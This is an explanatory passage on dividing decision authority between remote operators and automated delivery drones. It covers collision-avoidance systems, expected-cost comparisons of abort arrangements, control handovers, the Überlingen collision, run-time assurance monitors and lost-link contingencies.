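A company should be careful about copying these averages. The pilots had five encounters in every 40-minute trial, so they were expecting trouble, whereas a delivery operator might go a whole shift without an encounter. Rorie and colleagues also excluded one pilot whose responses were extremely slow. That was reasonable for their comparison, but a delivery system has to be safe even when its operator responds that slowly. In *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2023) let the pilot's delay vary at random in one version of their model, which is closer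 to what a designer needs than a single figure.

Detection ranges vary too. UST Media describes a large drone operation that uses small microphones to hear other aircraft up to two miles away. At 80 metres per second, two miles gives about 40 seconds of warning, or 33 seconds before the helicopter crosses the well-clear boundary. The original 28-second budget would leave the operator 5 seconds to spare. But two miles is the maximum range, so a drone that always waited for approval would sometimes wait too long.

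The company can use different arrangements for different encounters. The drone could ask for approval when it hears a helicopter early and act alone when it hears one late. Rorie and colleagues suggested a similar "working agreement", in which the automation could avoid traffic by itself if the pilot was already dealing with alerts from another aircraft.

### How real systems divide alerting and action

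Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects other aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The pilot then has to carry out the maneuver. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS chooses its advice by projecting what would happen if the pilot responded after five seconds and then accelerated steadily.

Pilots often don't correctly follow instructions from TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL used radar data from busy European airspace to check pilots' responses to the first instruction in each encounter. They were following 55% of these instructions correctly after eight seconds and 54% after 12 seconds. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the opposite direction. These were professional pilots at the controls, and TCAS had already worked out what they should do. SESAR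 Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot, a solution Airbus had already developed.

The newer ACAS X family has separate versions for large and small drones. They divide the work differently:

| System | Aircraft | What it provides | Who normally acts | Expected start of first manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Airliners | A traffic warning, then an instruction | Pilot | Within 5 s |
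| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Guidance for staying well clear, then an instruction | Remote pilot, or the drone if it has automatic response | Within 5 s |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | One level of instruction | Drone | Within 1 s |

NASA researchers call the guidance for staying well clear "suggestive", meaning that the pilot decides whether and when to use it. An instruction to prevent a collision is "directive", and the pilot must obey it. Smith (2023) draws this distinction for the helicopter version of ACAS X. With early detection, the pilot of a large drone can therefore make the first decision, with the directive instruction as a backup.

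ACAS sXu gives only directive guidance, and its designers assumed that the drone would respond automatically. EUROCONTROL says a pilot can respond instead, but would normally take 5 to 10 seconds to start the first manoeuvre. At a closing speed of 80 metres per second, the extra delay compared with an automatic response would bring the helicopter 320 to 720 metres closer. A company could still put an operator in charge of this step, but the designers did not optimise the system for that.

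A person and a system can also share a decision, with the system acting only if the person does not. EUROCONTROL describes detect-and-avoid systems that instruct the remote pilot and start the manoeuvre themselves if the pilot does not respond. The pilot can then end the manoeuvre. Inagaki describes a similar system that stops combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot does not. Both are at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person intervenes.

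Under the time budget, such a system could wait 14 seconds after detection at 2 km and still avoid a collision, but only about 6 seconds if the drone has to stay well clear. A quick operator might respond within 14 seconds, but hardly anyone would manage it in 6.

Letting a person veto an automated action before it happens can be efficient when there is time to wait. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant with three kinds of automation. One needed the operator's approval, one acted unless the operator vetoed it, and one acted and then reported. Inagaki reports that the veto arrangement was expected to finish soonest, but acting and then reporting put the least mental load on the operator. A delivery company that wants both speed and a light workload may have to compromise.

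ACAS sXu responds automatically, but its response depends on human judgements made months or years before the helicopter appears. For the ACAS X family, engineers choose how to weigh a collision against an unnecessary turn by assigning penalties to these and other outcomes. They then calculate the best action for each situation, allowing for uncertainty about what the other aircraft will do, and store the results in a table that the system uses in flight.

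On airliners, avoiding terrain takes priority over avoiding other aircraft. ACAS sXu reverses this, because a small drone hitting the ground is likely to do less harm than one hitting an aircraft with people on board. Riedel considers the reversal sound. It would be much harder to defend over a school playground, so a company might still want to restrict where the drone flies.

Unnecessary turns also carry risks. Riedel points out that pilots start to ignore a system that gives too many needless alerts, and that a needless manoeuvre can disturb other traffic or even cause a collision. Two aircraft that manoeuvre without coordinating can be in more danger than if only one had manoeuvred. The standards for small drones therefore rely on the drone alone to manoeuvre. They assume that the other aircraft's pilot cannot see the drone, and they forbid the drone from broadcasting its position.

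As of April 2025, Europe had not approved any of the drone versions of ACAS X for use in its airspace, according to EUROCONTROL, and manufacturers also sell avoidance systems that use other methods. But ACAS sXu is a useful comparison because its designers faced the same shortage of time as a delivery company and assigned the avoidance action to the drone.

### Weighing a missed hazard against a needless abort

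When a person and a machine would both have enough time to decide, the company needs another way to choose between them. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed comparing the expected value of each option, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They designed the method for detecting failures, but it applies to any hazard.

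The method needs two error rates for each party. A miss is a failure to notice a real hazard, and a false alarm is a reaction to a hazard that isn't there. It also needs the probability of a hazard and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, which are the same whoever decides. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost is:

*(hazard rate × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (no-hazard rate × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)*

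In this example, which uses invented numbers, a drone is about to lower a parcel into a garden. There is a person under the drop point 1% of the time. Missing that person costs 10,000 units on average, given that most people would step aside. Aborting unnecessarily costs 10 units, for a wasted trip and an annoyed customer. The drone misses 2% of the people who are there and aborts 5% of the time when nobody is. The operator misses 5% of the people who are there and aborts 1% of the time when nobody is.

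For the drone alone, misses cost 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000, which is 2 units per drop. Needless aborts cost 0.99 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.5. The total is about 2.5. The company could also combine the two parties, either by letting each of them abort the drop or by requiring them to agree before aborting:

| Who can abort | Miss rate | False-abort rate | Expected cost per drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
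| Operator alone | 5% | 1% | 5.1 |
| Only both together | 6.9% | 0.05% | 6.9 |
| Either one | 0.1% | 5.95% | 0.7 |

The operator is right about 99% of the time and the drone about 95%, but the operator costs twice as much. Most of the drone's mistakes are needless aborts, which cost little. A company that compared only overall accuracy would wrongly choose the operator over the drone.

Letting either party abort has the lowest cost by a wide margin. A person gets hit only if both the drone and the operator miss them, which happens in 5% of 2% of cases, or one in a thousand. However, nearly 6% of deliveries are aborted needlessly. Requiring both parties to agree to abort almost eliminates needless aborts, but the drone will lower the parcel onto someone if either party misses them. This arrangement costs 6.9 units, which is not much better than the 9.9 units for cancelling every delivery.

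Letting either the person or the drone abort a delivery is the more careful arrangement, because both must then agree before the parcel is released. "Only both together" may sound more careful because it involves two checks, but it requires both to agree before the delivery is stopped.

### What the result depends on

The calculation multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the drone and the operator make their mistakes independently. But if both look through the same camera and the sun is shining into it, both could miss the same child. At worst, the operator would miss everyone the drone missed. Letting either abort would then cost about 2.6, slightly more than letting only the drone abort, because the operator would prevent no additional accidents and add a few needless aborts.

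The operator's check still reduces the expected cost unless the operator misses more than about 95% of the people the drone misses. If the operator missed half of them, the expected cost would be about 1.6 units per drop. With independent errors, the check saves 1.8 units per drop, but the company also has to pay the operator, so the check is worth having only if it costs less than that.

How the company presents the decision can affect how much the errors overlap. An operator who sees "area clear" next to the picture may agree without looking properly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites earlier experiments in which people kept relying on an unreliable warning system when they would have done better to ignore it, and puts the threshold at a reliability of about 75%. To make the errors more independent, the company could show the operator the picture before the drone's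 verdict, or use a second camera.

The operator must also be watching. Suppose the operator is distracted or busy with other work and looks at only half the drops. If the drone goes ahead unless the operator stops it, the average cost rises from 0.7 to 1.6, because the drone decides alone on the other half. If the drone waits for approval and goes home without it, the cost rises to 5.3, because half the customers get nothing. If both must agree before the drone can abort, the cost rises to about 53, because the drone cannot abort when the operator isn't looking.

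On these numbers, silence should mean "go ahead", even though nobody can undo the action. If failing to spot a person cost more than about 47,000 units, silence should instead mean "stop". A company that delivers heavy parcels or uses fast-falling pods might easily pass that point, while one that lowers a sandwich slowly on a tether might not.

The hazard rate matters just as much. If a person were under only one drop in a thousand, all four arrangements would cost between 0.6 and 0.7, so the company could choose the simplest. At one in ten thousand, requiring both to agree before aborting would cost the least, about 0.07, because nearly every abort would be needless. A company should therefore measure how often people stand under the drop point in each setting before it decides who should look for them, since a quiet back garden and a park on a Saturday may need different arrangements.

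Expected value is only one possible criterion. It treats one miss as exactly as bad as a thousand needless aborts, and some people will object to weighing an injury against late deliveries, however many there are. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. For example, a company could set a maximum acceptable miss rate and then choose the cheapest arrangement that meets it. With a limit of 1%, the only arrangement that would qualify is the one that lets either the person or the drone abort.

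### When stopping is dangerous

Letting either party abort works for the parcel because aborting is safe and cheap. Some actions have no safe way to stop.

Suppose the drone is coming back with very little charge and has to land. The same check for people applies, with the same error rates and the same cost of 10,000 for a miss. But if the drone aborts, it may run out of power and fall somewhere nobody has checked. Say that every abort now costs 1,000 units on average, including the justified ones. (Counting justified aborts in the earlier example would have added only about 0.1 to each result.)

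| Who can abort | Safe abort | Dangerous abort |
|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | 2.5 | 61.3 |
| Operator alone | 5.1 | 24.4 |
| Only both together | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Either one | 0.7 | 69.0 |

The order is now reversed. Letting either the drone or the operator abort is the worst arrangement, because the drone's frequent false alarms send it back into the air with a nearly empty battery. Requiring both to agree is the best, but only if the operator is there. If the operator watched only half the landings, the cost of this arrangement would rise to about 58, hardly better than the drone alone. The company would probably do more good by making the drone head home earlier, so that it has enough battery left to abort a landing safely.

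Airline pilots face the same problem when an engine fails during takeoff and they have to decide whether to stop or continue. The rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. Once it has reached V1, the rule is to take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. Inagaki writes that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise an engine failure alert, understand it, decide and start braking. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure.

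Inagaki modelled the expected loss from wrong and late decisions about whether to abort a takeoff, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority. The pilot should have it far below V1, the highest speed at which the crew can still decide to stop safely. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the circumstances. The authority shifts because there is less time to decide as the aircraft speeds up and a late decision to stop is more dangerous, not because the pilot becomes less skilled.

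Cockpits showed "Engine failure", which the pilot had to interpret as "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards. Inagaki suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, improving the display helped, but decisions were still less accurate than when authority could move between the person and the computer.

A drone avoiding a helicopter reaches a point, like V1, after which finishing the manoeuvre is safer than stopping it. The stop-and-hover command that the NASA experts wanted would be useful over a garden, but if an operator used it halfway through a descent, the drone could end up hovering at the helicopter's height. The designer has to work out when the drone reaches that point and what it should do with a conflicting command that arrives later. With a link delay of 2 seconds, a command sent before that point may reach the drone after it.

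## Passing control between operator and drone in flight

The best party to make a decision can change during a flight, as Inagaki found for an aborted takeoff. A company that lets control pass between operator and drone has to decide who may start the handover and plan for the seconds when one party is letting go and the other has not yet taken over.

### Who may start a change

Researchers distinguish four arrangements:

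| Arrangement | Who may start a change | Example on a delivery flight |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable autonomy | The operator | The operator notices a crane near the route and orders the drone to wait for approval before changing course |
| Adaptive automation | The machine, when a measurement crosses a threshold | Software lets drones reroute themselves once the operator has three alerts open |
| Mixed initiative | Either | The operator can take over the drop, and the drone can take over to avoid a helicopter |
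| Shared control | Nobody, because both act at once | The operator steers, and the drone adjusts the steering to miss a mast |

Adjustable autonomy, which Hussein and Abbass call adaptable autonomy, keeps the person in charge, but they point out that it gives the operator one more task. An operator who is too busy to reroute four drones may also be too busy to delegate the rerouting. Adaptive automation removes that task, but the machine then sets how much authority the person has, and it takes some away just when the person is least likely to notice.

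If drones start rerouting themselves at three open alerts and stop at two, an operator who clears one alert gets the job back, then loses it again when the next alert arrives. A designer can prevent this with a wider gap, so that the drones take over at three alerts and hand the job back only when none are left. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) includes measures of the whole mission among its triggers for changing autonomy, to check that the change improves the result.

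*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) adopts Jiang and Arkin's common definition of mixed initiative, which requires each party to have permission to "intervene and seize control". A system in which the drone can only ask for help does not qualify. The permission can cover only some functions. Hussein and Abbass suggest letting the automation start a change of control when time is very short and the person start it otherwise. That would suit a delivery flight, where the operator has minutes to think about a storm but only seconds if a helicopter appears.

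Papers use these names inconsistently. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) uses "adjustable autonomy" for systems in which either the person or the machine can make the change. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) reserves the term for changes that people start. A company's manual should therefore list who can start each change rather than rely on the label.

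### Steering together

In shared control, the operator and the drone both send commands, and software combines them. The usual method is a weighted average:

*u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_drone*

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors, such as a speed and direction, and *a* is the operator's share, from 0 to 1. The drone follows only the operator when *a* is 1 and ignores the operator when it is 0. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a fixed *a* of 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb, for a remotely driven ground robot.

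Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second towards a mast 10 metres away. The operator commands it to slide left at 3 metres per second, and its own software commands it to slide right at the same speed. Either command alone would move it 6 metres sideways in the two seconds before it reaches the mast. If the commands are blended equally, with *a* at 0.5, they cancel out and the drone flies straight into the mast. If it needs 2 metres of clearance, every value of *a* between one third and two thirds causes a collision.

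*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) showed that averaging two safe paths can produce an unsafe one, because the person and the machine may each choose a good way round an obstacle with no safe path between them. This happened in robot arm simulations for *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), even when the simulated person's inputs were nearly ideal. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) notes that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will go wrong. Blending nevertheless remains one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

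Varying the weight does not remove the problem. For another ground robot, *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) sets it as follows:

*a = max(0, 1 − d/d₀) × max(0, 1 − (Δ/Δ₀)²)*

The distance to the goal is *d*, the difference between the two commands is Δ, and *d₀* and Δ₀ are limits that the designer sets. When *d* is half of *d₀* and Δ is half of Δ₀, the operator's share is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. The operator gets more influence near the goal and less when the commands differ more. Reducing the operator's influence is reasonable if their hand has slipped, but it would also happen to an operator who turns sharply away from a wire that the robot has not detected.

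Trautman's alternative is to keep several possible paths open for both the operator and the drone, and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. In the mast example, the software would pick left or right. It would need a good model of what the operator is trying to do, but a delivery company can usually avoid needing one because its operators rarely steer. They can send an order such as "pass on the left" and leave the drone to fly it.

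### From alert to confirmed transfer

Most changes of control on a delivery flight will probably begin with a takeover request, an alert by which the drone asks a person to make a decision or assume control. Suppose a drone loses its satellite positioning between two tall buildings and needs someone to fly it by camera into the open. A careful design might work like this:

1. The drone detects that its position estimate is unreliable, stops, and uses its cameras to hover roughly in place.
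2. It sends an alert that gives the reason, the time left and the actions still available.
3. One operator accepts, and the rest of the team's screens show that the drone has someone.
4. The drone checks that the operator's controls are in a safe position and that the command link is fast enough, then switches to manual.
5. The operator's screen shows the new mode, and the operator makes a small movement to confirm it.
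6. In open sky, the operator hands control back and waits for the drone to confirm that it has resumed its route.

The drone keeps control until the fourth step. If nobody accepts before the time runs out, it carries out a contingency action.

An alert may leave the operator too little time to take over, and an operator who does take over in time may still respond badly. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite a driving experiment in which people took over sooner when they had five seconds instead of seven, but drove worse. Other drivers benefited from a first warning 20 seconds before the request. A drone could also give an early warning, for example when its satellite signal starts to weaken.

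An alert can also leave out what the operator needs to know. Gundappa and colleagues describe a drone that becomes unstable in strong winds at high altitude while its camera shows a mountain. An operator who sees only the camera image might climb to clear the mountain, when the right response is to descend out of the wind.

Mode confusion, or mode error, occurs when the operator is mistaken about what the drone is set to do, so it behaves unexpectedly. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020), in *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, report a crash during a switch from software to manual control. The handheld controller's throttle was in the wrong position, and the drone responded to it as soon as the switch took effect. They also warn that a remote pilot often cannot tell which way a drone is facing, so "forward" could send it in any direction. They suggest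 having the drone turn to line up with the pilot before the handover. That would help a firefighter in a field, but an operator in an office miles away would need the camera view and the map to be aligned.

Software can catch some of these errors before the switch. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew drones with small monitoring programs that gave a warning before a dangerous change of mode, such as engaging the autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the team proved that the monitors' code matched its specification. The proof covers only the conditions that somebody thought to specify, and a monitor for missing GPS would not have prevented the throttle crash.

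The worst outcome is that neither party is in control. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) warns of moments between levels of autonomy when neither the person nor the machine fully understands the situation. For example, an operator might accept control of a drone and then look at the map, assuming the drone will hold its place, when it has switched to manual control and is drifting with the wind. To limit the drift, the drone can take control back and hover if it receives no input for a couple of seconds. In an m:N team, two operators might each assume that the other has accepted control. Requiring a named person to accept prevents this mistake.

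### What people did in tests

Gundappa and colleagues tested five designs of takeover request on 400 people recruited online, with no drone experience required. Each person watched ten simulated flights with one design. The drone flew itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then got into difficulty, for example with a damaged propeller and trees ahead. A ten-second alert followed, and the person then had seven seconds to choose one of six responses, such as climbing, turning left or landing immediately.

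The simplest alert was a pair of beeps. The second design also highlighted the relevant icons, and the third added a spoken explanation in full sentences. People chose correctly 49% of the time with beeps alone, 51% with highlighting added and 57% with both highlighting and speech. The other two designs shortened the sentences to fragments or lit up each icon only when the voice mentioned it, but neither improved accuracy or speed.

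The researchers then excluded seven of the 20 scenarios, mostly because people had noticed the problem but chosen the wrong response. In the remaining 13, accuracy was 49%, 57% and 68%, and speech made a statistically significant difference. The larger gap calls for some caution because the researchers chose this subset after looking at the answers. The paper also gives the same figure for beeps, 48.74%, for all 20 scenarios and for the 13, which would be an odd coincidence. The researchers advise against reading much into the size of the effect because the scenarios are not a representative sample of real flights.

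Five of the scenarios that Gundappa and colleagues dropped may be the most useful to a designer. In each, a propeller or camera had failed, there was an obstacle ahead, and an icon showed that landing was impossible. Many people chose to land anyway. The alert explained what was wrong, but nothing drew attention to the landing icon, because it was not part of the cause. The researchers suggest also highlighting information about the possible responses. A real system could also remove or grey out the responses that will not work.

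People took about three seconds to choose. With the first three designs, they missed the deadline and blamed a lack of time in only about 3% of all trials. Gundappa and colleagues conclude that five seconds might be enough. This seems optimistic, because between a third and a half of the answers were wrong. The participants also had nothing else to do and knew that an alert was coming. Professional operators would have more training but also other drones to look after.

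*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied a far smaller but much more experienced group of six pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of a city centre. In seven-minute sessions, they supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. Each drone could fly itself, follow points the pilot placed on the model, or be flown directly by the pilot.

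FleetScape lets the pilot fly only one drone by hand while the others fly themselves, sort out conflicts between their routes, and return or hold if they have a serious problem. When a pilot takes over a drone, its marker turns yellow on the model and the map, and the status board and control panel change to "Manual". In early versions, the view also swung to follow the selected drone. Pilots found that this made them lose track of the rest of the fleet, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

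To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of progress on the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, on a 10-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

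The larger fleets still covered more points in total, but their pilots knew less about individual drones, and they need that knowledge to take one over. With five drones, some pilots rerouted them to finish the job faster, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with alerts. One pilot took manual control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. When a drone lost GPS, the pilot flew it into the open and then returned it to its automatic mission.

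Six people are too few for precise conclusions, and Xu and colleagues call the study exploratory. The evidence that FleetScape made changes of control clearer comes from the pilots' comments, and there was no comparison group using ordinary screens. The simulation also left out communication delays, and a pilot whose commands arrive two seconds late would find it much harder to fly between buildings by camera.

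### What researchers propose

Some of the most ambitious ideas from 2026 have less evidence behind them. *Computing on the Fly*, which came out of a workshop of 47 experts in December 2025, proposes "graded autonomy" that lets people rejoin the control loop in an emergency without destabilising the drone. It describes a possible future in which one operator supervises 50 delivery drones, and it recommends displays that show the evidence behind a drone's choice and how uncertain it is. The paper estimates that this will take three to five years to develop, so it is a research agenda.

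Butler and colleagues also point out that operators and drones represent tasks differently. An operator may want a drone to deliver to the north entrance if the weather is clear and otherwise wait. Current systems require this instruction as low-level parameters, so whoever has to change the plan later can't see its purpose.

Language models could help with that translation. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for firefighting, search and rescue, and guarding industrial sites. It is "agentic" because language models break an instruction into steps and call on other software to carry them out. One model interprets the request, and others handle schedules, locations, drone movements and a summary of what happened. Ordinary software does the calculations and the flying. The operator previews each movement and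 has to approve it.

This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the drone stays where it is if the operator does not answer. The preview is useful because instructions in ordinary language are easy to misread. One of the paper's examples is an order to move drone 5 to a building, followed by "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone". If the operator has dealt with drone 7 in between, "it" could mean either drone. A preview that highlights the drone on the map would expose the mistake, but one that shows only coordinates probably wouldn't.

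Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated the system with real ground vehicles and drones but do not report how accurately or quickly operators used it. For deliveries, it seems best suited to instructions that cover many flights and can wait a minute, such as keeping drones away from a street party. In an emergency, an operator would lose several seconds describing the problem in a sentence and then reading a preview.

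### When commands conflict

When the operator and the drone can both issue commands, the designer has to decide whose command takes effect if they disagree. *Human-in-the-Loop Teleoperation Modes for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kuru, 2024) proposes five ways for a person to work with a drone. In the one Kuru calls collaboration, the drone can object to a command that it calculates will cause a collision, but if the operator insists, the drone obeys and the operator is accountable. Kuru also writes, however, that the drone carries out the operator's commands only if it judges them safe, and otherwise follows its own. Both rules are defensible, but they conflict when the operator insists on a command that the drone judges unsafe.

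A collision in 2002 showed how dangerous this kind of ambiguity can be. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both aircraft, then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

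The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. According to a reconstruction of the Tupolev's last minute by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out, "It says 'climb'", and another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's first instruction to descend, killing all 71 people on board both.

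The aircraft might have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS had coordinated its instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. If the Boeing had stayed level and waited for the controller, the Tupolev would at least have been moving away from its height. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to the controller only 13 seconds before the collision, so he had little chance to discover the conflict.

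ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says its 1997 training guidance already advised pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. But BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found that the regulations and manuals as a whole were incomplete and "partially contradictory". It listed this among the underlying causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller to work alone at night. A rule of precedence must be the same in every document and in everyone's training, because a crew cannot work out which manual is right in 36 seconds.

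ICAO procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one TCAS instructs. Once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path. TCAS ranks first partly because its information is fresher and more accurate than the controller's radar, as FlightGlobal explains. However, warnings of a stall, dangerous wind changes or the ground take priority over TCAS, and UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* lets pilots depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

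People do not always follow even a clear rule. David Learmount described a later incident in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored an instruction to descend and obeyed a controller's order to climb. The other aircraft was also climbing, as its own system had instructed. The two aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

A delivery company has an advantage here because it can build precedence into the software. It does not have to give the same party priority every time. For example:

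| Conflict | Command that takes effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is about to release a parcel, and the operator orders it to stop | The operator's | Stopping is safe, and nobody can undo a release |
| The operator orders a release, and the drone detects someone below | The drone's | The same reason |
| The drone is avoiding a helicopter, and the operator orders it to hover | The drone's | Stopping halfway could leave it in the helicopter's path |
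| The drone's obstacle sensors have failed, and the operator steers it away from a wire | The operator's | The drone lacks the information |
| Two operators send different routes | That of the operator who accepted the drone | Only one person should command it at a time |

The operator also has to know when the drone has overruled a command. If the console accepts a hover order and shows nothing more, the operator may send the order again or direct another drone into space that the first one has not left. The console should show immediately that the drone is avoiding traffic and has rejected the order. At Überlingen, the controller had to wait until a pilot had time to tell him that an aircraft was avoiding traffic.

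### Limits on both parties

Some limits apply whether the operator or the drone is in control. A geofence is a boundary in the drone's software that keeps it inside an approved area or outside a forbidden one, such as an airport. Flight-envelope limits keep variables such as speed, climb rate and tilt within safe ranges for the aircraft. If an operator orders a turn that is too sharp for a heavily loaded drone, the drone turns only as sharply as it safely can.

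The designer must also rank these limits. Suppose a drone can avoid a helicopter only by crossing a geofence. Entering a neighbourhood that has asked for less noise is better than a collision, but entering the approach path of a runway might replace one danger with another. A drone that treated all geofences as equally strict would make the wrong choice in one of these cases.

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to software that is too complex to check fully. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, flies the drone most of the time. When a monitor detects signs that the drone is approaching a safety limit, it hands control to a much simpler controller that engineers have been able to verify. *GURU* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of AI agents, traces it to Simplex, an arrangement Sha described in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation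 Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to restrict the complex controller's authority, since nobody can prove that it will always behave well.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to succeed. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a geofence and can slow by 4 metres per second each second. It needs 50 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the drone travels another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to act at least 60 metres from the boundary. Allowing for a position error of 5 metres raises that to 65 metres.

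A more cautious setting also has a drawback. If the monitor switches at 150 metres, the simple controller will interrupt many flights that would have turned in time, and customers near the edge of the area may not get their deliveries. The designer also needs a rule for switching back. Otherwise the complex controller could regain control, steer towards the boundary again and be switched off a second later.

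*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a monitor that runs on separate hardware and supervises the software of a drone swarm. To keep hazardous failures below one in ten million flight hours, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of the relevant faults. A monitor that caught 99% would miss about 11 times as many faults as one that caught 99.91%. These figures come from a mathematical model, and hardware tests have not yet been done.

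Separate hardware does not help much if both controllers depend on the same wrong information. A monitor that uses the same faulty GPS receiver will calculate that the drone is safely inside the fence. Identical software is a related problem, because a single bug can affect every drone in the fleet at once. *GURU* cites nuclear power, where engineers deal with such shared faults by using different designs for the systems that back each other up.

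A monitor can also check the operator's commands. Most run-time assurance checks for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system for self-driving vehicles that checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its trip without entering a restricted area or exhausting its budget. A delivery drone could apply the same check to a reroute that is clear of obstacles but leaves too little battery to get home. It could then reject the command and offer a shorter detour while the operator still has time to choose.

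### When the command link fails

If the command link fails, even a drone that normally waits for approval of every turn has to make its own decisions, because hovering is also a choice and uses up the battery. People can then influence it only through the instructions they gave it beforehand.

The drone first has to determine whether the link has failed or only dropped for a moment. Brief drops are common, and a drone that turned for home after every missed message would deliver very little. Butler and colleagues set a target for 2028 of groups of drones that can keep coordinating securely through five-second blackouts. The link can also fail in only one direction. An operator may still receive the drone's position and assume that it is receiving commands, so the screen should show when the drone last acknowledged one.

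Once the drone has decided that the link is down, it has three main options:

| Action | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The link is likely to return soon, and the air around the drone is clear | It uses battery and may block other drones |
| Return | The drone has enough charge, and its route and base are clear | It may fly for miles without supervision, into airspace that has closed since it lost contact |
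| Land | The drone is failing or cannot get home, and there is a safe place nearby | It may come down on people, traffic or water, and someone has to collect it |

Holding is often the best first step because it leaves the other options open, but the battery limits how long the drone can wait. Suppose the drone has enough charge for eight more minutes, needs five to get home and must keep one in reserve. It can hold for two minutes, or only one if a headwind adds a minute to the trip. The drone should recalculate this limit as it waits, because a fixed time that is safe near the base could strand it at the far end of its range. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover and would have to circle, which takes up more space.

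Returning to base suits many delivery flights because the drone lands at a known place with staff nearby. It works less well when one failure affects many drones. If a phone mast goes down, nine drones could reach the same base together, with nobody able to control the order in which they land. Butler and colleagues describe a similar problem at charging stations, where drones following the same battery rule compete for power at the same time. Giving each drone a different waiting time or a different base would spread out their arrivals.

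Over a city, landing at once is usually not the most cautious choice, even though it ends the flight soonest, because the drone leaves a route that people have checked and lands in an unchecked spot. Landing at once makes more sense if the company has surveyed emergency sites along the route. A drone with a failing motor may have to land even without a surveyed site.

The choice also depends on what else has stopped working. If a drone loses GPS, an operator can fly it by camera, as the FleetScape pilots did in simulation. If it loses its link to the operator, it can use GPS to fly home. If it loses both, it has to navigate by its cameras and other sensors, and a short flight to the nearest suitable landing place may be safer than a long one back to base.

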